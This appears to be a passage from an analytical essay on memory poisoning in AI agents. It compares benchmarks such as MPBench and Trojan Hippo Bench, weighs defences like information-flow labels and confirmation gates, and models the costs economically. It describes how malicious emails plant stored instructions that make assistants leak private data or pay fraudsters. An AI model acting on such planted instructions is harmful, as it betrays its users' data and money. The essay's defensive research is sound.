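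Most of the gap between HERMES and OpenClaw arises after poison is stored. Over the shared classes, HERMES stored poison about twice as often as OpenClaw, but stored poison was nearly four times as likely to influence HERMES. The difference is clearest for conditional commands. The two agents stored them at similar rates, but the stored commands influenced HERMES 92.76% of the time and OpenClaw 13.79%. If the explanation given for the gap is right, automatic loading matters more than permissive writing.

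### Does MPBench show a tradeoff?

MPBench measures how easily agents are exploited, but neither the main text nor the appendices report how well either agent does ordinary work. The claim that HERMES gains something from its riskier design is therefore an assumption. The missing data also makes the false-fact results hard to interpret. OpenClaw stored only 8.33% of the false facts, although they carried no obvious sign of an attack. It may have been good at telling false facts from true ones, or it may have stored hardly any facts of either kind. The benchmark includes 2,997 harmless examples, some of which contain information worth saving, but Dash and colleagues used them to test detectors and did not report how often each agent saved the honest information.

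HERMES may not have the more useful memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of HERMES with two memory stores, limited by default to 2,200 and 1,375 characters, or roughly 600 words in all. OpenClaw kept its memories in ordinary files and searched them for up to six relevant excerpts. Always having 600 words in view may be better for a handful of preferences, while searchable files seem better suited to a long project. HERMES, which was easier to poison, may therefore be less useful for some of the long tasks that Dash and colleagues have in mind.

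The two agents also differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap, and another model might behave differently in both. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark put the attack in a labelled block beside the user's request and told the agent to treat that block as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch that material with a tool and might get no such warning.

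Results from Chen, Xie and colleagues suggest that the gap between OpenClaw and HERMES is not robust. They tested both agents with their built-in memories on 310 cases, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the malicious content, recalled it, acted on it and produced a specified harmful result. Averaged over the three models, attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time on OpenClaw and 53.1% on HERMES. Success rates varied much more between models. On HERMES, they ranged from 34.84% with MiniMax-M3 to 64.52% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

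These figures don't directly contradict MPBench. Chen, Xie and colleagues designed their tests to compare memory systems within one agent, and they avoid ranking the two agents. Some of their tasks also prompt the agent to use its memory. One published example contains an instruction to save the malicious rule in long-term memory, and in another the later task includes a request to search memory. Instructions like these would remove much of the difference between an agent that saves and loads memories freely and one that does so sparingly.

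The two benchmarks may differ because OpenClaw did well in MPBench largely by using its memory less. That would fit the strict view, since an agent that seldom consults its memory also gets little from the honest entries. But OpenClaw may instead have been more selective, which would count against the strict view. A test that gave both agents honest facts alongside the false ones could settle this. If OpenClaw stored 60% of the honest facts and 8% of the false ones, it would be telling them apart fairly well. If it stored only 10% of the honest facts, its apparent security would come mostly from storing very little.

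## The view that good design separates them

A stored entry can act as information, changing what an agent knows and tells the user, or as authority, determining what the agent does with the user's tools and money. The case for separation is that memory is useful mostly as information and harmful mostly as authority. If so, an agent could remember everything in a supplier's email and repeat it on request without letting the email control where a payment goes.

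The tests described so far give this view some support. LoCoMo and LongMemEval test whether an agent can recall facts, which it can do without the ability to take actions. The most damaging attacks depend on that ability. For example, Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT and the one in Trojan Hippo Bench both rely on the agent sending out the user's data. Lin and colleagues describe attacks in which a retrieved memory overrides the user's explicit instruction and determines which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what arguments.

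The split works less well for procedural memory. A skill is useful because it tells the agent what to do, so an agent that gave its skills no authority would get little from them.

### Roots in computer security

A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its permissions. The name comes from an essay by Hardy, *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, also called *The Confused Deputy*, describe an attack in which a user names the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system confirms that the compiler may write there, and the compiler overwrites the billing data.

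The user supplied only a file name, and the compiler acted on it with its own authority. Similarly, an agent with memory holds the user's credentials and could use them to pay someone named in a stranger's email. Das and colleagues analyse their attack as a confused deputy, in which the agent mixes up the user's instructions with content it has retrieved.

Biba's 1977 integrity model ranks programs and data by trustworthiness and stops less trustworthy data from flowing upwards. Young's *Modeling Integrity* lists three policies that Biba proposed and notes that only strict integrity had much lasting influence. Under strict integrity, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to data more trustworthy than itself. Biba's looser low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but then drops the program to the level of the least trustworthy data it has read.

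Goguen and Meseguer defined non-interference in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Group A does not interfere with group B if nothing A does changes what B can observe. For an agent's memory, A is whoever writes the untrusted content, and B is anyone who can see the agent's actions. If the agent runs twice with the same user requests and the same random choices, but with different emails in its memory, strict non-interference requires it to take exactly the same actions both times. A proof of non-interference covers every possible email, including attacks that an attack success rate leaves out because no one tried them.

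### How information-flow control works in an agent

Information-flow control enforces rules like these with ordinary software outside the language model. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an agent called FIDES that labels data, passes the labels on and checks them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, extended it into an agent called Prudentia, which also lets the user raise a label. The full procedure has four steps:

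1. Label the source. Software around each tool labels whatever the tool returns. The user's own request is trusted (T), and the body of an outside email is untrusted (U).
2. Pass the label on. Anything derived from several pieces of data takes the label of the least trustworthy one, written T ⊔ U = U. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, and so is a memory entry based on that summary.
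3. Check the label before an action. A payment tool may require trusted inputs. If a call depends on untrusted data, the system blocks it, whatever the model has decided.
4. Let the user raise trust. The user can endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from U to T.

FIDES also labels data by who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read text derived from both. A tool that sends data out can check every recipient against the data's list of permitted readers. If a planted memory told the agent to forward the user's tax details to an attacker, the call would fail this check because the attacker is not on the list.

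Once a model reads an untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is also labelled untrusted, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy, and the system has to block every consequential action that follows. FIDES avoids this by hiding the email from the model that does the planning, an idea Simon Willison proposed in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. The planner sees only a placeholder, which it can pass to a tool or to a quarantined model that has no tools of its own.

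Suppose the user wants the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner fetches the emails as placeholders, has the quarantined model write a summary into another placeholder, and passes that placeholder to the messaging tool. The emails affect the message's content, but not who receives it or whether the agent sends it.

Sometimes the plan has to depend on what the emails say, as when the user asks the agent to schedule a meeting if anyone has requested one. The planner can then send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receive only the answer. An attacker who controls an email can change that answer but can't use it to pass the planner an instruction, because the answer is a single bit.

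### A payment address learned from an email

Suppose a user receives an email claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and asks the agent to save the new account number. The sender may be the supplier or a fraudster.

The agent labels the body of the email untrusted. The quarantined model extracts the account number, which inherits the label, and the agent stores both with a record of which email the number came from. On Thursday, the user asks which account the supplier uses. Showing an answer is not a consequential action here, so the agent displays the number and adds that it came from Monday's email.

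The user then asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The planner calls the payment tool with the stored number in the payee field. The tool requires a trusted payee, and the number is not yet marked as trusted, so the tool blocks the payment. The agent shows the user the exact number, its source and the payment it is for, and asks for confirmation. If the user confirms, perhaps after phoning the supplier, the system marks the number as trusted for payments, and the agent can pay next month's invoice without asking again.

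The fraudster has gained an entry in memory and one chance to fool the user. Without the check, the same email could have redirected every later payment. The honest supplier's email requires one confirmation from the user. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, use a similar example, with an invoice on Monday and a payment on Tuesday, and point out that the attack needs no malicious instruction. The agent can follow every step correctly and still pay the wrong account.

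However, if the user reads the number off the screen on Thursday and types it into the payment request, the system trusts it as the user's own input. The only protection left is the note about where the number came from.

### What FIDES and CaMeL achieved

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced a related agent, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program before it has access to any untrusted content, and a quarantined model interprets that content as the program runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts. Because the program is written first, CaMeL's plan can't change in response to what the tools return. The FIDES planner works one step at a time and can read untrusted content, but doing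 so rules out some later actions.

Both teams tested their agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues ran the following comparison with GPT-4o. The completion rates are for runs without an attack and give the four settings equal weight.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
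|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 50% |

The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. Under the benchmark's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with checks.

FIDES stopped the attacks but completed 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. About 24 points of that gap appeared even with the checks off, so they came from the model's trouble with placeholders. Better models should narrow the gap. With checks on, FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with OpenAI's o1. But Costa and colleagues reviewed the tasks that FIDES failed with GPT-4o and found that most failures were intended results of the policy. Many banking tasks, for example, required the agent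 to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what an attacker would want it to do.

CaMeL's losses look similar on the same benchmark. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from designs of this type, including FIDES and CaMeL, at up to 30%. CaMeL did much worse on AgentDyn, a later benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL configurations tested there completed no tasks.

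Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to these designs because they give an ordinary agent credit for every action it takes, including consequential ones that a careful user would want to approve first. They therefore counted the tasks that an agent could finish without approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. On this measure, labels make an agent more useful because they show which actions don't need a human's approval. The argument is less persuasive for people who would let an ordinary agent act without asking.

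### Extending labels to persistent memory

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, so none of these results covers persistent memory. Several designs from 2026 do cover it, and all of them have to keep an entry's label attached while the agent summarises, stores and retrieves it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* makes this a condition of safety, so a note that the agent writes from untrusted content must have no more authority than the content did.

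*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records which retrieved entries influenced each new one, and how strongly. If a chain of strong influences leads back to an outside source, the system treats the new entry as untrusted. The agent can still recall it, but the system refuses sensitive actions that depend on it. This is more selective than lowering trust in everything the model writes after reading one email, though the strengths are only estimates and attackers may find ways to make untrusted entries pass as trusted. In a deliberately vulnerable set-up, attacks succeeded in all six banking tests without the defence and in none with it.

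*AgentKernel* (2026) also labels each entry separately, rather than applying the worst label in a session to the whole session, and marks retrieved memories as data that the agent must not execute. This mark is weak protection if only the language model enforces it. Agents in MPBench were told to treat outside material as untrusted, but they still stored much of the poison.

SPA goes further by hiding stored values from the planner. The planner sees a description of each value, such as its format and what it represents, and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The system then checks the labels throughout the plan. Girrens and Wang tested SPA by splitting AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests, in which later requests depended on earlier results. With stored values visible and no label checks, the agent completed 65.9% of tasks. Hiding the values lowered this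 to 62.5%, and then adding the label checks lowered it to 35.3%.

Keeping the text away from the planner thus lowered performance by about 3 points, while withholding authority lowered it by about 27. This casts some doubt on the claim that usefulness comes mostly from information. The tasks often required the agent to act on what it had learned from outside, and about 45% of runs with the checks on ended because the system rejected the plan. But SPA gives the user no way to endorse a value, so a rejected plan ends the request. The experiment also provides little evidence of how much the checks improve security, because attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time before the checks were added, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they barely tested delayed poisoning.

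PerMIT has that missing step. Its planner can read an untrusted memory only after the user, or a language model acting on the user's behalf, approves it at a confirmation gate. The gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original request, and each approval covers only that value for one specific tool. Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo Bench with the poison already in memory. Each cell below gives average task success, then attack success.

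| Model | RAG memory, no defence | PerMIT, gate approves everything | PerMIT, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86%, 0% | 97%, 0% | 93%, 0% |
| GLM-5 | 73%, 10% | 93%, 10% | 88%, 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68%, 80% | 91%, 10% | 91%, 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99%, 20% | 89%, 0% | 83%, 0% |

With three of the four models, PerMIT was more useful than undefended RAG and at least as secure. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 20% to 0%, but task success also fell by 16 points. PerMIT searches memory with a different and apparently better reader, which may explain much of its advantage over RAG. The two PerMIT columns use the same reader, so comparing them avoids this problem. In that comparison, letting the model refuse approvals lowered task success by 0 to 6 points and stopped the remaining attacks.

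This is the best evidence so far that a memory can keep most of its usefulness while losing most of its exploitability. But the zeros are provisional, because Jiang and colleagues did not try attacks revised specifically to fool the model at the gate.

### Legitimate influence from untrusted sources

Strict non-interference would prevent any email, honest or malicious, from influencing the agent's actions. But a colleague's request for a meeting and a client's list of corrections are untrusted data that should change what the agent does. Das and colleagues tested a provably secure policy on their email assistant and reduced attack success to 0%, but the downside varied widely with the task.

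Defenders of separation can reply that a practical design needn't go that far. Costa and colleagues reject non-interference as too restrictive a standard for secrecy. Their system, FIDES, blocks direct flows of secret data but accepts that an observer might infer something from the agent's choice of tools. A policy can also set different rules for each of a tool's arguments, for example by requiring a message's recipient, but not its text, to be trusted.

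PerMIT shows how much of the original guarantee can survive. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be two runs with the same user input, random choices and starting conditions, but different untrusted content. Let DT be everything that the system displays to whoever is at the gate, including the decisions made there, and let Beh be everything the planner does. Jiang and colleagues prove that

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

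Untrusted content can therefore influence the planner only through something that appears on the display. Jiang and colleagues machine-checked the core of the proof. The theorem lets defenders know to look at the display, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will make the right decision about what they see there. A user at the gate can also phone the supplier, so the limit on judging entries by their text no longer applies.

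Endorsement works only if users pay attention to what they endorse. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which users who see too many prompts start approving without reading. Prudentia reduces the number of prompts by asking the user to endorse data instead of individual actions. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once rather than approving ten tool calls. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7%.

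Fewer prompts also mean that more depends on each one. Endorsing a whole email also endorses any instruction buried in it. PerMIT's approvals are narrower, but they don't record what the approved value was for. If the agent confused two suppliers whose accounts the user had already approved, PerMIT could let it pay the wrong one. Endorsement seems best suited to rare, important decisions, such as a change of bank details, where one more question adds little work and the user has a reason to check.

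### False beliefs

Karunanidhi also objects that rules restricting what untrusted data can make an agent do don't help when the agent merely accepts false data as true, because it can give a false answer without taking a forbidden action. For instance, giving the wrong number of playlists breaks no rule about tools. Labels can't detect the falsehood either, because they record where a statement came from, not whether it is true. Jiang and colleagues say the same of PerMIT, where "trusted" means that the user typed or approved a value.

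Published security figures can leave out this problem. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, they discounted, among others, those that altered the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking confidential data. They also note that a malicious email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would then send. Discounting such attacks is reasonable if the aim is to stop hijacked actions, but someone who relies on the summary has still been misled.

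Defenders can answer that a false belief does less harm when the agent can't act on it, and that the same labels can help the user judge it. Users have more reason to check a claim when the agent introduces it with "according to an email from an unknown sender" than when it states the claim as its own knowledge. A developer could also require trusted sources for some answers, such as those about medication, and accept that the agent will sometimes be unable to answer.

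This reply is fairly strong for an agent that makes payments or sends messages, because the worst outcomes require an action that the system can block. It is much weaker for an agent whose job is to answer questions. There, the attacker wants to change the answer, and a user who believes it may carry out the harmful action themselves.

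## The view that the price depends on what the agent is used for

Banning an AI agent from sending email takes away almost none of its value if it only answers questions, but most of its value if it handles someone's correspondence. Cases like this suggest a view between the other two. Each security restriction breaks only certain tasks, so how much value the agent loses depends on how much of its work consists of those tasks.

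If this view is right, there is no general answer to whether a useful memory must be exploitable. A company whose agent has to act on facts from strangers' emails faces something like the dilemma in the strict view, but one whose agent only needs to remember what its own users say may be able to secure the memory without making it much less useful.

The view could be false, because it requires defences to harm some tasks much more than others. If every defence made an agent slightly worse at everything, the loss of usefulness would hardly depend on the agent's job. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 works on defences, gives some reason to think the harm is uneven. It sorts defences by whether the agent can still do context-dependent tasks, in which the right action depends on what the agent reads while working. Some defences prevent the agent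 from doing these tasks at all, and others allow them only with a person's help.

### Trojan Hippo Bench

The most detailed evidence comes from Trojan Hippo Bench, in which a malicious email plants an instruction in an assistant's memory and the assistant later emails the user's private information to the attacker. Das and colleagues built an assistant that could read and search an inbox and write, reply to and forward emails. They tested it with four types of memory: a sliding window, which keeps the full history until the context window is full, then drops the oldest text; RAG, which retrieves the eight most similar passages; Mem0, which retrieves the ten most relevant facts; and an explicit list, which loads in full into every session.

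The attacker can inject instructions only indirectly, by email, but knows the system prompt, the tools and the type of memory. This is realistic for a public product, since anyone can set up a similar assistant and experiment on it. The attacker finds out that an attack has worked only when the stolen data arrives.

Das and colleagues searched for attacks on each combination of topic, memory and defence instead of relying on a fixed set. A language model proposed variants of the malicious email, and the researchers' software tried each one on a fresh copy of the assistant. Another model scored the attempt from 1 to 10 and explained what had gone wrong, and the search continued from the better variants. The researchers then tested the best email on four new cases with different names and wording. Each attack success rate covers 60 runs, from four cases, five sensitive topics (finance, health,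 legal matters, tax and identity) and three repetitions.

When 100 ordinary sessions separated the poisoning from the sensitive conversation, attacks on the undefended assistant succeeded 80–100% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the memory system, and 15–85% of the time with GPT-5-mini. The rates with Gemini showed no steady decline between 0 and 100 sessions. Emails tuned against GPT-5-mini and used unchanged on the larger GPT-5 succeeded 70% of the time with RAG but never with Mem0.

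These percentages are less precise than you would expect from 60 runs. When Das and colleagues put the 100 ordinary sessions in 20 random orders, the success rate with RAG had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. A gap between 85% and 5% is probably real, but a gap of 10 or 15 points may not be.

### Which tasks each defence breaks

Each of the four defences interrupts the writing, the retrieval or the sending that the attack depends on:

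- Short entries: the system cuts stored passages from 512 characters to 80, so the condition that triggers the attack and the instruction to send data tend to end up in separate passages.
- User messages only: the system stores what the user types and discards the assistant's replies, along with any email text they repeat.
- No writes after untrusted reading: once the assistant has read or searched the inbox, the system saves nothing more in that session.
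- Information-flow policy: the system labels any session or memory entry exposed to inbox content as tainted, and blocks all sending from tainted sessions.

The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a RAG memory. The seven kinds of ordinary task were run without an attack.

| | No defence | Short entries | User messages only | No writes after untrusted reading | Information-flow policy |
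|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after about a million tokens (word fragments) of other text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95% | 85% | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that used the inbox | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reply to an email with wording the user supplies | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
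| Reply using something from an earlier session that used the inbox | 95% | 75% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply using something from an earlier trusted session | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 99% | 89% | 89% | 71% | 71% |
| Harmonic mean | 99% | 88% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success | 85% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

Three of the four defences cause losses as concentrated as the view requires. Storing only the user's messages damages one kind of task and leaves the other six at 100%. Blocking memory writes after the agent reads untrusted content prevents the two kinds of task that depend on memories from inbox sessions. The information-flow policy prevents two kinds of reply. The fourth defence, keeping entries short, causes moderate losses across four kinds of task.

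The loss in performance also depends on the type of memory. Storing only the user's messages lowered Gemini's average by 18 points with Mem0, instead of 10 with RAG, mainly because long-term recall suffered too. Das and colleagues couldn't apply this defence to the explicit list, because the assistant chooses what to save there and didn't reliably keep the user's words separate from everything else.

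The tests probably make some defences look less harmful to an agent's usefulness than they are, because none of the seven tasks seems to need a fact that appears only in an email. Storing only the user's messages would make such a fact unavailable, yet this defence scored 100% on both kinds of task that draw on inbox sessions, so the user must have stated the relevant facts. It would do more harm to the usefulness of an assistant that has to remember a supplier's new delivery address from the supplier's email.

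The other feature is the information-flow policy's score of 100% on replies that use something from an earlier trusted session. Das and colleagues describe this task as one where the assistant reads an email and then sends a reply. The policy forbids that sequence, and they expected it to block the reply. Perhaps the test didn't require both steps in one session. If the true score were 0%, the policy's arithmetic mean would be 56% instead of 71%.

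### What the guarantee assumes

The 0% attack rate for the information-flow policy has better support than the other rates, because Das and colleagues prove that the attack cannot succeed if the system follows the policy's rules. The system allows the assistant to send data only from an untainted session. The assistant saved the poison after reading the inbox, when the system had already labelled that session tainted, so the system gave the new entry the same label. Retrieving the entry then tainted the later session, so the system would not allow the assistant to send the data.

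Each step relies on every copy of the attacker's content keeping its label. If one copy loses its label, the later session counts as untainted and the assistant can send the data. This might happen in Mem0, which compares new facts with old ones and merges them inside the memory system, not in the conversation. If the software didn't count that comparison as retrieval, it could merge a tainted fact into a new entry and label the result untainted. A developer could also forget to list a tool, such as a newly connected shared calendar, as a source of untrusted content. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer describe the running system.

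Under complete labelling, the policy also restricts the assistant more. A session that retrieves one tainted entry becomes tainted, as does everything saved in it afterwards. With an explicit list, one tainted entry would taint every later session, and the assistant could not send anything until someone removed the entry. Separate tests of seven kinds of task may not show how quickly this would happen to someone who uses the inbox every day.

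### The frontier depends on the work

On the arithmetic mean, three of the five designs in the table form the Pareto frontier: no defence, storing only the user's messages, and the information-flow policy. Storing only the user's messages dominates short entries. The information-flow policy dominates blocking writes after untrusted reading because it is just as useful and slightly safer.

Without memory, attacks on the assistant still succeeded 5% of the time, possibly because it could find the malicious email in the inbox again. Storing only the user's messages gave the same success rate for attacks and made the assistant far more useful, so removing the memory isn't on the frontier either. This is a problem for the strict view, at least for tasks like these.

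The harmonic mean leads to a different choice because it also puts short entries on the frontier. The information-flow policy scores 0% on this measure and stays on the frontier only because no other design reduces attacks to zero. A developer who needs every kind of task to work at least some of the time would have to reject that policy and choose between short entries and storing only the user's messages.

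Neither average describes an actual user. Das and colleagues tried to estimate how often people need each kind of task but found no suitable data. One study of office email found that people reply to about 38% of messages, but no assistant was involved. The categories in LongMemEval reflect what its designers wanted to test. So Das and colleagues made up three profiles, which they describe as plausible rather than data-driven. The two kinds of reply that the information-flow policy blocks get 9% of the weight in the recall-focused profile, 16% in the balanced profile, and 27% in the email-heavy profile.

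Applying these weights to the scores for Gemini and RAG gives the following usefulness figures.

| Defence | Recall-focused | Balanced | Email-heavy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 85% |
| Short entries | 94.3% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 30% |
| User messages only | 86.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 5% |
| No writes after untrusted reading | 91.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 5% |
| Information-flow policy | 90.1% | 83.6% | 72.3% | 0% |

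Compared with no defence, the information-flow policy lowers usefulness by about 9 points for the recall-focused user and 26 points for the email-heavy user. For the recall-focused user, the policy is both more useful and safer than storing only the user's messages, because that user often asks what the assistant suggested earlier. For the other two users, storing only the user's messages is more useful than the policy. The assistant and the attacks are the same for all three users, so the rankings differ because the users do different work.

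### Putting a price on attacks

A frontier shows which designs are worth considering but not which one to choose. For that, a developer also needs to know how much damage attacks are likely to do. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, provided the standard way to weigh that damage against the cost of security. They describe a firm's information by the probability that someone attacks it (t), the probability that an attack succeeds (v) and the loss if it does (λ). Without further security, the expected loss is v × t × λ. Spending z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the expected net benefit is

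[v − S(z, v)] × tλ − z

A firm should keep spending on security until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected loss. In one example that fits Gordon and Loeb's formulas, a firm that expects to lose $400,000 does best by spending $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach. Spending more would lower the risk further but cost more than it saved.

So the best place to spend money is where it most reduces the expected loss, which isn't always where information is most vulnerable. Das and colleagues found a clear case of a defense that sacrificed usefulness for too little protection. When they applied short entries to the explicit list with Gemini, usefulness fell from 74% to 59%, and attacks still succeeded 85% of the time.

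For an agent's memory, much of the price of a defence is lost usefulness. Let x be the frequency of attacks times the damage that each successful attack does, measured in units of full utility. An x of 1 means that, if every attack succeeded, the damage over a year would equal the value of an assistant that completed every task that year. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, x is tλ. If u is a design's usefulness and a is its attack success rate, its net value is u − ax. The three designs on the arithmetic-mean frontier then have these net values:

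- No defence: 0.99 − 0.85x
- User messages only: 0.89 − 0.05x
- Information-flow policy: 0.71

The undefended assistant and the one that stores only the user's messages are equally good when 0.10 = 0.80x, or x = 0.125. Storing only the user's messages and the information-flow policy are equally good when 0.18 = 0.05x, or x = 3.6. So having no defence is best when x is below 0.125, the information-flow policy is best when x is above 3.6, and storing only the user's messages is best in between.

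Suppose a perfect assistant would be worth $1,000 a year and a successful attack would cost the user $10,000. Leaving the assistant undefended would be best only if the yearly chance of an attack were below 1.25%. The information-flow policy would be worth using only if that chance were above 36%.

The exact thresholds are only illustrative and shouldn't guide anyone's decisions. The upper one is especially fragile because it depends on three successful attacks in 60 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for that attack rate is about 1% to 14%, which would put the upper threshold anywhere from 18 down to 1.3. The upper threshold also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding an eighth, equally common kind of task that required a fact found only in an email would lower it to 0.75 if storing only the user's messages scored 0% on that task and the information-flow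 policy scored 100%.

The user's work affects the threshold even more. The information-flow policy becomes the best choice at an x of about 3.4 with the email-heavy weights and about 0.2 with the recall-focused weights. Two people who face the same risk could therefore have good reasons to choose different defences for the same assistant.

Gordon and Loeb's rule of thumb is that a firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of its expected loss on security. They proved this for two families of the function S, assuming that a firm can buy security in small amounts. A developer choosing among four defences can't do that. When x is just above 0.125, the undefended assistant's expected loss is about 0.106, and storing only the user's messages costs 0.10. Spending 94% of the expected loss is then the right decision, so the 37% rule would be misleading.

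### Nobody knows x

The calculation can be no more reliable than its estimate of x, and the thresholds span a wide range. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple procedure for estimating the probability of an attack. They also exclude catastrophic losses. Comparing averages is a poor guide to such losses because most people would pay extra to avoid any chance of ruin.

Microsoft's count of promotional prompts is the closest thing to field data on poisoned memories, but it omits how many users were exposed, so it can't be used to calculate a rate per assistant. The researchers also searched for links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which would miss the attack in Trojan Hippo Bench because it arrives as ordinary text in an email. The damage is just as hard to estimate, because some of the prompts promoted food and recipe sites, where a biased recommendation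 may do little harm, while others promoted sources of health and financial advice.

A developer may still be able to decide without a precise figure. Under the equal-weight calculation, someone who is confident that x lies between 0.5 and 2 should store only the user's messages, wherever in that range x falls. But few developers have grounds for even that much confidence.

A more useful memory may also increase x. People are likely to tell more to an assistant that remembers well and give it access to more accounts, which leaves more for an attacker to steal. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a similar effect for firms that adopt AI in general. A more capable system (higher θ) is more productive, but firms with weak controls also give it more access, so a breach does more damage. Let μ be the firm's readiness to use AI and λ the severity of a breach. When λθ is above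 1 and the firm has chosen its best level of security spending, solving Choi's model gives the best level of deployment as

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

as long as this is positive. With μ = 3 and λ = 4, raising capability from 1 to 2.25 lowers the best level of deployment from 1 to 0.25. In a high-loss setting, then, a firm may do best to use a better system less. Choi does not claim that capability and access always go together. A firm that gives a system only the access each task needs can avoid the effect, as the view that good design separates usefulness from exploitability would predict.

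### Attackers respond to defences

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the threat stays constant while the firm chooses its defence. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) instead lets attacks arrive in bursts, but an attacker may also choose targets based on their defences.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false news items that lead AI trading agents to buy or sell shares, shows how quickly an attacker's incentives can grow. An item costs less than one cent to produce, and a false report of good news led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place orders worth $16,000–17,000. The study estimates that an attacker who traded ahead of those orders could make about $10 per agent, or $10,000 from one item if 1,000 agents read the same feed. This attack doesn't need persistent memory, and the profit is an estimate for an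 attacker with more resources, but the same reasoning applies to a poisoned email that works on every copy of a popular assistant. The x that each user faces would rise as more people adopted the assistant.

This undermines the case for leaving assistants undefended while attacks are rare. If x is 0.05 today, no defence is the best choice in the illustration. But if every developer makes that choice, attackers will have many assistants on which attacks succeed 85% of the time, and x will probably rise.

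Attackers can also change their methods. Das and colleagues allowed for this in part by tuning the malicious emails against each defence, but their attacker could not put text in the user's messages. If storing only the user's messages became standard, attackers would have a reason to switch to "Summarize with AI" buttons, whose text this defence would store because it arrives as a user message. If that raised their success rate against the defence from 5% to 20%, the defence would be the best choice only when x was between about 0.15 and 0.9.

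### Vendors choose the defence and users bear the loss

In the calculation so far, the person who benefits from the memory is also the one who suffers from an attack. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argues that insecurity often results when these are different people. The main example is fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

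The vendor of an AI assistant is in a similar position. Better recall attracts customers, and years of stored memories make them reluctant to switch to a competitor. If an attacker steals a user's tax details, the user bears most of the loss. Suppose x is 3 for the user, but the vendor bears only 2% of the damage and benefits in proportion to the assistant's usefulness. The vendor then acts as if x were 0.06 and prefers no defence. For the user, the undefended assistant has a net value of 0.99 − 2.55 = −1.56, which is much worse than having no assistant. Storing only the user's messages would raise that value to 0.74.

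An assistant's memory may contain a client's medical history or a colleague's salary, so some losses fall on people who had no say in which defence the vendor chose. Choi finds that when breaches harm outsiders, the best level of deployment for a firm can be higher than the best level for society.

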